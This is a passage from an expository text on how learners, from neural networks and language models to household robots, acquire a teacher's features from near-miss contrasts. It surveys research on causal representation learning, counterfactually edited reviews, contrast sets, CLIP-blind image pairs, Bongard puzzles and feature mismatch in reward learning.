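These theorems assume that somebody can pair images factor by factor. Biologists who study cells usually can't observe the underlying variables directly, and those variables affect one another. Researchers in *causal representation learning* study how many interventions are needed to recover such variables. An *intervention* changes how one or more variables get their values, and a *perfect* intervention cuts a variable off from its causes. The learner compares many measurements made with and without each intervention, and doesn't need two measurements of the same cell.

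In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) studied the case where all relations are linear. They proved that, given data from the undisturbed system, one perfect intervention on each hidden variable is enough and, in the worst case, necessary.

One of their examples shows what goes wrong when nobody changes a variable. Two instruments give the readings x₁ = −2a + 2b and x₂ = 2a − b, where a and b are hidden variables. The variance of b is 1, and a = n − b, where n is independent noise that also has a variance of 1. The system can also be described with b and c, where c = a + b. Then c equals the noise n, and the readings become x₁ = −2c + 4b and x₂ = 2c − 3b. Both descriptions predict a variance of 13 for x₂, or 6.25 if an intervention cuts the variance of b to a quarter. They also agree about x₁, so experiments of this kind on b can't distinguish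 them.

If an intervention on a makes a independent of b and gives it a variance of 1, the variance of x₂ falls to 5. A change in c alone couldn't explain this, because b contributes 9 to the variance in the description that uses c.

Squires and colleagues tested their method on 500 simulated systems, each with five hidden variables and ten measured ones. The estimates improved as the number of samples rose from 2,500 to 250,000. In a more realistic simulation based on lung cancer cells, the effects were weaker, and they used between one million and 100 million samples. Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal (2024), in *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants*, extended the rule of one intervention per variable to systems with more hidden variables than measured ones.

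Far fewer interventions can be enough if each can change several variables at once. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) proved in *Beyond identifiability* that in linear systems the number of interventions need grow only with the logarithm of the number of variables, even if the learner isn't told what each intervention changed. For any two variables, one intervention must change the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. The proof also requires data from the undisturbed system and a condition on the noise.

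With twenty variables, six interventions can meet the requirement about pairs of variables. There are twenty ways to choose three interventions out of six, so each variable can be changed by a different set of three. Each intervention then changes ten variables at once, which makes it a very far miss, but the variables can be separated by the pattern of changes across all six. This seriously weakens the idea that a teacher must isolate features one at a time, though it reduces only the number of kinds of intervention, and each kind still requires many measurements.

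Nonlinear systems, which include most images, are harder. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) reviews results for general nonlinear systems that require at least two perfect interventions per hidden variable. Researchers have since relaxed the requirements, but their methods separate the variables less completely. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) allows interventions on several variables at once, but a recovered variable may still be mixed with some of its direct causes. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) weakens the usual conditions further and recovers blocks of variables. A learner that recovers blocks could distinguish changes in different blocks, but a near miss within one block might still look like several changes.

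It can also be hard to know whether a set of interventions is good enough. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) fitted a model with 12 hidden coordinates to recordings from a macaque. For an estimated 93.3% of coordinate pairs, at least one intervention affected one coordinate but not the other. The paper cautions that this result doesn't validate the condition its theory needs, because nobody knows what the interventions really changed.

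### Whose factors the network learns

The results on image pairs refute the strong thesis as a claim about where learning must start. A network can begin with none of the teacher's features and learn them from contrasts, without any explanation. These results support the main objection more strongly than the human experiments do, because the people in those experiments already shared most of their features with the experimenter.

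But the pairs reflect the teacher's feature vocabulary. Suppose one teacher makes pairs by sliding mugs along one side of the table or the other. A second teacher pairs the same pictures so that only one of the mixed coordinates from Locatello and colleagues' formula changes at a time. The factors within each set are independent, and both sets fit the single images equally well. Both teachers can meet the conditions of the theorem about pairs, so each network will learn its own teacher's features, and the second will count two changes where the first counts one.

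*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that there is no unique true causal representation, and that the choice of which one to treat as the ground truth is arbitrary. If so, nothing in the world determines which interventions count as changing one variable. That may go too far for practical purposes, since a person can slide a mug along a table much more easily than along a curve generated by a formula. But what is easy to change depends on the hands or instruments used.

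The shared structure has therefore moved from the learner's head to the procedure that generates the pairs. Somebody has to be able to change the factors separately, or at least in suitably overlapping groups, and has to do it for every factor and a great many times. The learner contributes an expectation that a good description will show only a few changes in each pair. (A model that has already formed its features before it sees any pairs is a different case.)

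The household robot's owner would find most of this difficult. If two things always change together, a network can treat them as one factor. That hardly matters for the mug and its shadow, but it matters for "on the coaster" and "covered". To separate those, the owner has to think of something like the napkin. No collection of image pairs could teach the robot to leave alone a guest's mug that looks exactly like the others.

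## Minimal edits shown to trained language and vision models

Networks trained from scratch on image pairs take on the features used by whoever made the pairs. But most models that people teach today have already formed their features from huge collections of text or pictures. They may well have the feature the teacher means, along with thousands of others. In that case, a near miss mainly has to show the model which feature to use.

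The best-documented experiments use text, where anyone can make a near miss by changing a few words.

### Rewriting film reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to edit 2,440 film reviews, half positive and half negative, so that each gave the opposite verdict. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. The original and edited reviews together form *counterfactually augmented data*, which pairs each text with a version showing how it might have read with the opposite label.

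Some edits were tiny. In a review of a sports film, one worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in the description of a scene and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Others put quotation marks around a compliment to make it sarcastic. Workers spent about five minutes on each review and earned $0.65 for it.

The method works by elimination, like the two photographs of the mug. In the original reviews, "horror" tended to appear with negative verdicts and "romantic" with positive ones. Both words are rival features, though imperfect ones, and simple models learned to use them. The editors had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data "horror" appears about equally often with each verdict and no longer predicts either.

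The table shows accuracy for two of the study's five kinds of model. One is a simple classifier that weighs individual words. The other is BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text.

| Training reviews | Word classifier, original reviews | Word classifier, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
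| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

After training on original reviews alone, the word classifier did no better than chance on the edited ones. BERT scored only about five points lower on the edited reviews than on the originals, presumably because it already had better features for praise and complaint. When trained on the mixture, both models did much better on edited reviews and slightly worse on original ones.

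The gains also appeared on other kinds of text. Kaushik and colleagues tested all five kinds of model on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. Training on the mixture beat training on the same number of original reviews in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points.

Two workers edited each review, and they mostly disagreed on the smallest change that would reverse its verdict. Both workers changed only about a quarter of the places that either one changed. The overlap was 42% for reviews of up to 50 words and 16% for the longest ones. A review has many near misses, and even people who share a language and an understanding of film reviews often pick different ones.

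The edits also changed something besides sentiment, since BERT could distinguish edited reviews from originals with 77% accuracy. This did little harm because the edited reviews, like the originals, were half positive and half negative, but it would matter if a teacher edited only the positive examples.

### What the editors leave alone

The results were less encouraging for *natural language inference*, the task of classifying whether a sentence follows from a description, contradicts it or does neither. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that adding edited examples helped no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones, and sometimes made models worse on deliberately tricky cases. They saw no obvious reason to pay workers for edits as training data if an edit takes about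 as long as writing a new example.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. In their example, a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It follows that "the two children near the lady are eating something". An editor could make this sentence false in several ways, including these three:

| What the editor changes | Edited sentence |
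|---|---|
| The verb | The two children near the lady are **drinking** something |
| The number | The **three** children near the lady are eating something |
| Negation | The two children near the lady are **not** eating **anything** |

Suppose the editor changes only the verb. The words "two", "children", "near" and "lady" now each occur once in a true sentence and once in a false one. A model that weighs each word by how well it predicts the label will give these words a weight of zero and rely entirely on "eating" and "drinking". It will then label a sentence that says three children are eating something as true.

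The model treats "two" the same way it treated "horror" in the film reviews. In both cases, the word stayed the same while the label changed. From the pairs alone, the model cannot distinguish an irrelevant word from a relevant one that the editor happened to leave unchanged.

The verb is therefore a rival feature, because "the verb must match" explains every label in the pairs just as well as the correct rule, "all the details must match." As the count of contrasts for a toy scene also implied, a teacher needs one contrast for every feature that might matter, but nobody has a complete list of those features for a real sentence.

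Joshi and He also prove a version of this in a simple mathematical model. Each example is a list of numbers, and each number equals the label (+1 or −1) times a fixed strength μ, plus random noise with a variance of 1. Some features are *robust*, which means that their relation to the label holds everywhere. Others are *spurious*, and their relation to the label may disappear in new data. The learner predicts the label from a weighted sum of the features. The best-fitting weight for a feature is

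w = μ / (1 + S)

where S is the sum of the squared strengths of all the features that still predict the label in training. An edit moves some features to the values typical of the opposite label and leaves the rest alone. In the combined data, a feature that no editor touches no longer predicts the label, so its weight falls to zero.

Suppose the squared strengths of the robust features add up to 1, and so do those of the spurious features. The next table gives the weights as multiples of μ. The error is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and those of an ideal model that uses only robust features, measured on new data in which the spurious features are pure noise.

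| Training data | Robust features that editors change | Other robust features | Spurious features | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Edits cover a quarter of the robust signal | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Edits cover every robust feature | 0.50 | – | 0 | 0 |

Complete edits are perfect, but edits that cover only a quarter of the robust signal nearly double the error. These partial edits remove the spurious features, as intended, but they also remove most of the useful ones.

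To see whether this happens in practice, Joshi and He sorted the edits for language inference by type and trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on one type at a time, with 1,400 examples in each training set. After training on edits that only inserted words, RoBERTa got 79% of new insertions right, compared with 75% after training on ordinary examples. But it got only 55% of edits involving negation right, compared with 69% after ordinary training.

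Some types of edit had broader effects. In a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, models trained on single-word replacements did better than ordinarily trained models on all five types of edit tested. Replacing words is a broad category, so these editors may have covered more of the features that mattered. In the inference task, accuracy on a different collection of sentences also rose as the training set included more types of edit while staying the same size.

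Edited training data helped the more capable model less. On that other collection, BERT did about equally well with edited and ordinary data, at 60.2% and 59.7%. RoBERTa, which had already learned from more text, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. Joshi and He suggest that stronger models can already pick out the useful features in ordinary examples.

Editors can even create a rival feature. Many of them made a sentence false by adding a word like "not", which made negation an even better predictor of contradiction than in the original data. On a test that adds "and false is not true" to sentences without changing their meaning, models trained on ordinary examples were 57.5% accurate, while those trained on edited examples were 49.6% accurate.

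If coverage matters so much, the smallest edit may not be the best one. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to produce looser rewrites of reviews, which changed the sentiment but also more of the wording. In some settings, training on these rewrites worked better than training on handwritten minimal edits. The looser rewrites would count as far misses in a lesson about blocks. They can still help a learner that already has good features and sees many examples, because the irrelevant changes differ from pair to pair and tend to cancel out.

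All of these models are small and old by current standards, and a current language model is unlikely to confuse two children with three. But training even a capable model on edited pairs alone leaves the same problem with the evidence. If the pairs never vary a feature, they can't show that it matters, so the model has to get that information from another source.

### Near misses as a test

Near misses can also show what a model has already learned. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues asked experts to make small changes to items from ten existing language tests, usually to change the correct answer. The edited versions of an item form its *contrast set*. A model is *consistent* on an item only if it answers the original and every edited version correctly.

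On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original items to 84.2% on the edited ones, and it was consistent on 77.8% of the sets. Another model's score on questions that involve counting and arithmetic fell from 79.9% to 54.2%. Members of the research team who had not written the edits also took four of the tests. They did about equally well on original and edited reviews, but on one reading test their score fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so some of the edited items were harder for people too.

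A parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammar, had some of the lowest consistency scores. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" describes the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. The parser got both versions right in 17.3% of 150 such sets. Choosing at random between the two readings would have given 25%.

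Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser relied mostly on whether "demanded" or "talks" has a stronger general association with "with", and made little use of the words that followed. That association is a rival feature that works well on ordinary test sentences. We can't tell from the score alone whether the parser also lacked a feature for the difference between commanders and urgency, or had one and gave it too little weight, because both would produce the same wrong answers.

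Formally, a contrast set is a sample of cases within some small distance of the original. In practice, Gardner and colleagues left that distance undefined and relied on experts to judge which changes were small. Nearness therefore depended on the experts' feature vocabulary, just as it depended on the programmer's in the arch program. This is reasonable for a test of whether the model's decision boundaries match people's. But as they point out, a contrast set can show that a model is wrong near a given case and can't confirm that it is right, because nobody can try every edit. The test will miss any feature the experts didn't think to vary, and training on their edits would have missed it too.

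The models in this study date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores illustrate the method and say nothing about present systems.

### Pictures that an encoder confuses

Pictures are harder to edit by hand than text, but researchers can search existing pictures for near misses. CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI released in 2021, learned to turn pictures into lists of numbers by matching them with their captions. Many vision-language models have used CLIP or a closely related encoder to process images.

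Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for pairs of pictures that CLIP confuses but people don't. They compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures alone. Each encoder represents a picture as a list of numbers. They compared these lists using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They kept pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them *CLIP-blind pairs*.

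The search thus relied on a second network's description to decide which pictures were really different. People then wrote questions about what they saw in the pairs, such as whether a dog faced left or right. The finished test had 150 pairs, with a question about each picture. Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

The models had to answer both questions about a pair correctly to score, so guessing would give 25%. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 38.7% in late 2023, and most of the others did worse than guessing. The differences they missed fell into nine groups:

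- the direction something faces or moves
- whether a particular detail is present
- an object's state, such as whether a flag is blowing in the wind
- number
- position relative to other things
- colour
- physical structure
- written text
- the camera's viewpoint

Tong and colleagues also tested ten encoders of the same general type on matching the pictures in each pair with short descriptions. The original CLIP matched 19.3% of pairs correctly, and the best encoder 39.3%. Larger encoders with more training data clearly improved on only two of the nine groups, colour and state. The original CLIP's low score was expected, because the researchers had chosen pairs that CLIP confused. The low scores of encoders with different training data are more informative. A likely reason for them is that people seldom mention details such as which way a dog is facing in captions, so training on captions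 does little to make an encoder represent those details.

These at first appear to be missing features, partly because adding another encoder helped. Tong and colleagues worked with LLaVA, an open model that passes CLIP's output to a language model. When DINOv2 supplied three quarters of the visual information, LLaVA's share of correct pairs rose from 5.5% to 18.7%. But its instruction-following score fell from 81.8 to 76.4 or below in such mixtures, apparently because CLIP's features fit language better. Feeding in both encoders' outputs side by side avoided this loss and raised the share of correct pairs to 16.7%.

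But a later experiment suggests that some of the features were present and underused. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) took a newer version of LLaVA and changed only how it chose its words. The method compares how likely each word is with and without the picture, and favours those that depend on it. With no new encoder, the model did about as well on the CLIP-blind pairs as the version with DINOv2's features added. This resembles what Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found for left and right. Near misses could help such a model because they only need to increase the weight of a feature it already has.

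Researchers have also tried to repair the encoder itself. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) brought CLIP's similarities closer to DINOv2's, which raised a small CLIP model's score on the matching test from 12.6% to 15.6%. This gain is so small that most of the confusions must have remained. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports better average scores than earlier repairs.

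Complete models have improved much more than these encoders, and not only on the simple spatial relations that *Lost in Space?* describes as largely solved. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) is a collection of tasks chosen because models tend to fail them. On the hardest of its three groups of tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66%. GPT-4V's score isn't evidence that current models can't tell which way a dog is facing.

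Viewpoint, one of the nine groups, improved less evenly. *MultiView-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can work out the layout of a scene from pictures taken from different positions. On a flat scene with three views, accuracy rose from 25% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 83% for Claude Opus 4.8. On a three-dimensional scene with a single view, it rose from 1% to only 24%. Entangled features are a plausible cause, because moving the camera and moving the objects can change a picture in similar ways, but a single view may also leave out some of the information. Models also had trouble reading clocks early in the year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best model read 50.1% of clock faces correctly, compared with 90.1% for people. Reading a clock requires measuring the angles of the hands and keeping track of which hand is which, and we can't tell from the score which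 part went wrong. Newer models have appeared since both tests.

Test designers still use CLIP to find near misses. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) uses pairs of pictures that have an average CLIP similarity of 0.95 but that people reliably tell apart. A high similarity score is therefore a poor guide to whether two pictures look alike to a person. It also doesn't prove that a larger model can't tell them apart, since a small difference in an encoder's numbers may be enough.

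### Six drawings that fit a rule and six that do not

In all of these tests, the questioner points to the relevant difference by asking about it, but in a *Bongard problem* the solver has to find it. The puzzles come from a book by the computer scientist Mikhail Bongard, published in English in 1970. Each has six simple drawings on the left that share some property and six on the right that lack it or share a contrasting one. The solver must state the rule. In problem 8, for instance, the shapes on one side are all at the right of their frames, and those on the other side are all at the left.

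Few of the drawings are near misses of each other. The shapes in problem 8 vary in many ways, and this variation rules out rival features, as it did in one worker's examples of zip codes. The puzzles therefore test whether the solver's vocabulary includes the feature Bongard had in mind, and whether the solver thinks to use it.

In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024) gave all 100 problems to eight models. OpenAI's o1 solved the most, 43, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 31 and GPT-4o with 25. Twenty people who attempted 99 of the problems solved about 47 on average, and the top five averaged about 63. None of the models solved problem 8, for which they suggested rules about distorted shapes, symmetry or curved lines.

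These suggestions don't fit the labels, so they are not quite rival features. The models may have lacked a feature for position, or they may have had one but failed to think of it and check it. To separate these possibilities, Wüst and colleagues gave the models a list of rules to choose from. With ten options, o1 solved 91 problems and GPT-4o solved 68. It seems that the models could often recognise the right feature once somebody named it, much like the novices who learned where to look on a chick. But having only ten options also makes it easier to succeed by elimination. With all 100 rules on the list, o1 solved 57 problems and GPT-4o solved 23, slightly fewer than GPT-4o had solved without a list.

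A newer system passed the human average. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 44 of 99 problems unaided. They then had it propose a dozen rules for each problem and write short programs to test them, which raised the total to 51. In a problem about elongated and compact shapes, a program can measure how circular each shape is and search for the cut-off that best separates the two sides. The program in effect gives the model a precise new feature for that one problem, and the twelve labelled drawings help to adjust that feature.

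The remaining errors had more than one cause. Even when Langenfeld and colleagues gave the unaided model the correct rule, it classified only 83.5% of held-out drawings correctly, so it misjudged some features that it could name. It also had trouble combining features. In problem 75, where a triangle lies on the concave side of an arc, the model never proposed the combined rule, although it could handle triangles and concave shapes in earlier problems. Until the model proposes such a combination, it is effectively missing from the vocabulary a teacher can use, even though the model has every part of it.

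Bongard's puzzles and their solutions have been available for decades, so the models may have encountered them in training. Langenfeld and colleagues swapped the two sides of the puzzles and found almost no change in how well the model classified drawings. This is reassuring, but they gave the model the rule in that test, so the result doesn't show whether the model remembered any rules when it solved the problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also several generations old, so its score is best read as a minimum for what current models can do.

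New puzzles avoid the problem of memorization. For *Bongard-RWR+*, Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025) generated 5,400 problems in which realistic pictures illustrate abstract rules of Bongard's kind. The best of four open models chose the right rule 91% of the time from two options but only 57% from sixteen. The researchers also note that if most of the pictures for "vertical" show trees, a solver may pick up a rival feature and think the rule is "nature" or "green", so they made a version with more varied pictures. In that version, a tree, a building and a standing person could all illustrate the same rule.

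In *RuleForge*, Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026) trained models on 86,000 computer-generated puzzles of this kind. When a rule has two conditions, some of the drawings on the wrong side are deliberate near misses that meet one condition and violate the other, so neither condition alone separates the two sides. The program that generates the puzzles also rejects any in which a simple alternative rule, such as one based on the number of objects, would separate the sides.

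Training raised one open model's accuracy at choosing the correct rule from 64% to 85% on new problems with familiar rules, and from 38% to 66% on combinations of rules that had not appeared together in training. The model had been trained on the parts of these combinations separately, so near misses evidently helped it combine known features, though far from perfectly. The training also included written explanations and descriptions of the scenes, so the near misses don't account for all of the improvement.

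Even this program can reject only the alternatives on its list. Xu and colleagues checked 1,000 of the test problems by hand and found 34 with an ambiguous or invalid answer option, which they had to correct before testing any model.

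## Teaching a robot a reward when its features differ from the teacher's

A model that misses the rule in a Bongard problem usually only gives a wrong answer, but a robot acts on the rule it has learned. A mismatch between the robot's features and the teacher's can therefore do harm, and under some simplifying assumptions we can calculate how large that harm could be. The calculation starts from a *reward*, a number that scores how good a situation is for the person the robot works for.

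Researchers often write a reward as a weighted sum of features. Suppose a robot carries a mug of coffee across a desk with a laptop on it. Its owner takes off 3 points for every second the mug spends above the laptop and 1 point for every metre of the route. The direct route is 1 metre long and keeps the mug above the laptop for 2 seconds, so it scores −7. A 1.5-metre detour around the laptop scores −1.5, so it is the better route.

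Few owners could state their weights as numbers, so the robot has to infer them from what the owner does, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. A common version assumes that people choose better routes more often, but not always, with the probability of each route proportional to e^(β × reward). A higher β means the person picks the better route more reliably. With β = 1, the owner above would choose the detour about 245 times as often as the direct route, while an owner who cared only about length would choose it about 0.6 times as often. Guiding the robot's arm along the detour is therefore strong evidence that the owner cares about the laptop.

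A demonstration is therefore a kind of contrast, because the robot compares the route the owner shows with the routes the owner could have taken. As before, more than one feature can explain the choice. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) note in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that a robot could explain one such demonstration by supposing that the person wanted to keep the cup upright, or simply likes curved paths. If the robot has only a feature for length, its best explanation is that its owner enjoys long routes.

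### What the learner cannot see

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, worked out how much a mismatch like this can worsen a learner's performance. They write φ(s) for the list of the teacher's feature values in a state s. The reward is ⟨w, φ(s)⟩, the sum of these values, each multiplied by its weight. The learner gets Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where A is a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns the teacher's list into the learner's. In the simplest case, A keeps some of the teacher's features and drops the rest, but it can also mix them.

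If two states differ by v in the teacher's description, they differ by Av in the learner's. When Av is zero, the states look identical to the learner. If a teacher labels one of them good and the other bad, the learner can't learn anything from the contrast. The condition Av = 0 makes the idea of a missing feature exact, and it covers combinations of features as well as single ones.

Such a gap is harmless if the reward doesn't depend on it. Haug and colleagues therefore define the *teaching risk* as the most reward that can hide in a change the learner can't see:

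ρ = the largest value of ⟨w, v⟩, for any v with Av = 0 and a length of at most 1

They scale the weights w to length 1, which keeps the risk between 0 and 1. Geometrically, ρ is the length of the part of w that A discards.

The example has five cells in a row. An agent starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at every step. The teacher has one feature per cell, which is 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise. Before scaling, the reward weights from left to right are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so the agent should go right.

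Suppose the learner can see only whether the agent is in the middle cell. The first and last cells are the worst and best places to be, but both look like "not in the middle". The contrast that matters most to the teacher is therefore useless as a lesson. When A simply drops features, the teaching risk is the square root of the share of the squared weights that it drops:

| Cells the learner can identify | Squared weights dropped, out of 2.5 | Teaching risk |
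|---|---|---|
| Middle | 2.5 | 1 |
| Middle and last | 1.5 | 0.77 |
| Middle, last and first | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Middle, last, first and fourth | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| All five | 0 | 0 |

To get from this risk to a loss of reward, we need to know how the learner learns. Haug and colleagues assume that it imitates. For each behaviour, μ is the list of totals that the behaviour accumulates for the teacher's features, with later steps counting for less. The learner finds a behaviour that matches the teacher's totals as far as it can see them. If it matches them perfectly, then

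lost reward ≤ ρ × ‖μ(teacher) − μ(learner)‖

where the last part is the distance between the two lists of totals. A small risk therefore guarantees a small loss, provided the learner imitates well.

If the learner imitates imperfectly, the bound gains an extra term, ε/σ. Here ε bounds the mismatch as measured in the learner's own features, and σ is how strongly the learner registers the change it detects most weakly, excluding changes it misses entirely. If it registers some feature at a hundredth of its true size, an apparent mismatch of 0.01 could be a real mismatch of 1. So a feature the learner barely registers can cause almost as much trouble as one it lacks.

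### Why the best demonstration can be a poor lesson

The best behaviour in the five cells is to go right as quickly as possible and then alternate between the last two cells. This earns a long-run average of 0.75 per step in the unscaled weights. Its mirror image goes left and alternates between the first two cells, earning −0.75. Both visit the middle cell equally often, so a learner that sees only the middle cell can't tell which one the teacher demonstrated. If it picks the wrong one, it loses 1.5 per step, close to the upper bound of 1.58.

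The teacher could instead go to the middle and alternate between the third and fourth cells, which earns only 0.25. The learner might confuse this with alternating between the third and second cells, which earns −0.25. This demonstration is therefore better in the worst case, but it doesn't help the learner tell which way to go. If the learner chose between the two matching behaviours with equal probability, its average reward would be zero after either demonstration.

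The best demonstration can also look like a mistake to the learner. If the middle cell were good, the teacher should have stayed close to it, and if it were bad, the teacher should not have walked through it from the left. Haug and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under a technical condition on the set of possible behaviours, whenever the teaching risk is above zero, the truly best behaviour is suboptimal under every reward the learner can build from its own features, except one that treats everything alike.

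Because demonstrations alone can't guarantee a good result, Haug and colleagues also let the teacher give the learner new features. For a person, this might mean pointing out an overlooked quantity, and for a car it might mean installing a sensor. A teacher who could add any feature would add the reward itself, so Haug and colleagues limit the choice to a fixed list. At each round, their method adds the feature that most reduces the teaching risk. In the five cells, it would start with one of the ends.

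They tested this on simulated grids. In one set of 100 runs, on grids with a few valuable areas and a few obstacles, the method usually began by teaching the learner to recognise one of those areas or obstacles. It did significantly better than adding features at random. Another method did slightly better, but it had to simulate the learner's progress with every candidate feature, so it was much slower and required knowledge of the learner's algorithm.

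The bound also turned out to be pessimistic, since learners often did well despite a fairly high risk. In the five-cell example, a learner that can identify only the middle and last cells has a risk of 0.77, but it would copy the best behaviour exactly. The agent has to keep moving, so it can spend half its time in the last cell only by alternating with the cell beside it.

### Zero risk without a shared vocabulary

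The teaching risk is zero whenever the learner discards only differences that don't affect the reward. This is a much weaker requirement than sharing the teacher's vocabulary. For example, a learner's only feature might be how many cells the agent is to the right of the middle, with negative numbers for the left. This learner has none of the teacher's five features, but the unscaled reward is always half its feature's value, so its teaching risk is zero. The teacher could still teach it by showing the last cell as good and the first as bad.

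Entangled features needn't create any risk in this model either, which supports the weak thesis. The robot whose camera sits at 45 degrees to the table loses no information, so it can give its own two axes different weights and arrive at the same reward.

However, the model covers only an easier case, in which descriptions are weighted sums of the teacher's features. In the block scene, Ed's feature E was true when S and G had the same value, and no weighted sum of S and G can express that. The model also largely fails to predict the effect of rival features, because the theory doesn't determine which of two behaviours the learner will choose if both look equally good to it.

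### When the teacher does not know the learner

All of this assumes that the teacher knows A, but someone who has just unpacked a household robot does not. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) studies teachers with mistaken ideas about their learners. The learner in the paper sorts cases into two categories instead of learning a reward. It keeps a score for every rule it considers possible and multiplies that score by 1 − η, where η is its learning rate, each time an example contradicts the rule. The teacher looks for the smallest set of examples that should bring the learner's error below a target.

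A mistake about the learner's starting scores is fairly harmless. If the teacher's estimate of each score is within 50% of the true value, the learner's error will be at most three times the target. A mistake about the learning rate can do far more harm. Suppose the true rate is 0.5 but the teacher believes it is 0.9. After three examples that contradict a wrong rule, the teacher expects the rule to have a thousandth of its original score left, but it still has an eighth, so the teacher stops too early. Devidze and colleagues found that this was the main cause of failure in their tests, and suggest checking the learner's actual progress before stopping.

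They also considered teachers who are wrong about the learner's features. The learner's error stays bounded if the teacher represents every case almost as the learner does and small differences in representation rarely change how a rule labels a case. They tested this with a simulated learner, 160 images of moths and butterflies, and 67 possible rules. Each image was a point on a plane, and teaching still worked well when the teacher's points were slightly away from the learner's.

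This result is of little help to someone who teaches with near misses. If the teacher sees cases only slightly differently from the learner, two cases that look identical to the learner must look nearly identical to the teacher. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a teacher who sees a clear difference where the learner sees none. It also weakens as the learning rate rises. It disappears at a rate of 1, where the learner abandons a rule after a single contradiction and a near miss is most informative.

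The teacher may be able to discover the mismatch by watching the learner. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, asked 87 people online to teach a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in an outer ring in the bin with the same shape. One version of the learner had no feature for shape, so it could not learn the rule for the outer ring.

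Each person taught the task twice, first without feedback and then with it. The feedback was that once the person had picked an object, the learner moved towards the bin where it expected the object to go. Without feedback, people who taught the learner that lacked shape greatly overestimated how well it had understood the outer ring. With feedback, their estimates were much more accurate. They also gave more examples, apparently persisting until they realised that the lesson could not succeed.

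The learner did worse with feedback than without it, perhaps because the extra examples pushed it to explain shape with features unrelated to shape. The teacher understood the learner better but still had no way to supply the features it lacked.

Another version of the learner had every feature it needed but started with a strong preference for the nearest bin. Here too, feedback led people to give more examples from the outer ring, and this time the learner improved. A teacher would at first find these two learners hard to tell apart, since both keep moving towards the wrong bin. The teacher can distinguish them only by continuing to teach and seeing whether the guesses get better.

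Huang and colleagues also simulated an ideal teacher that considered four possible learners, one with all three features and three that each lacked a different one. The teacher soon identified the learner from feedback, which worked because the actual learner was one of the four. A teacher can consider which of their own features a learner might lack, but doing so won't reveal a feature that only the learner has.

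Feedback from a real robot was harder to read. In a separate test, 17 students taught a two-armed research robot, the PR2, which turned its head towards the bin it expected. Only nine realised what the gaze meant. Others thought the robot was nodding or watching where the object came from. This test used only the learner with the strong preference, so it didn't measure whether people can detect a missing feature from a robot's gaze.

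### Leading the arm away from the laptop

A robot can sometimes detect that it lacks a feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) presents a method, FERL, for a robot whose owner has just pushed its arm away from the laptop. The robot estimates β, which measures how reliably the owner picks better routes. The estimate is high if some weighting of the robot's existing features explains the push, and low if every weighting makes the push look like a mistake, as happened with the best demonstration in the five cells. When the estimate is low, the robot infers that it lacks a feature and asks the owner to teach it one.

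The owner does this with *feature traces*. For the laptop, they place the robot's hand directly above it and lead the hand away until the distance feels comfortable. The robot assumes the new feature is strongest at the start, fades along the way and is close to zero at the end. It allows for some mistakes, since people's movements are imprecise.

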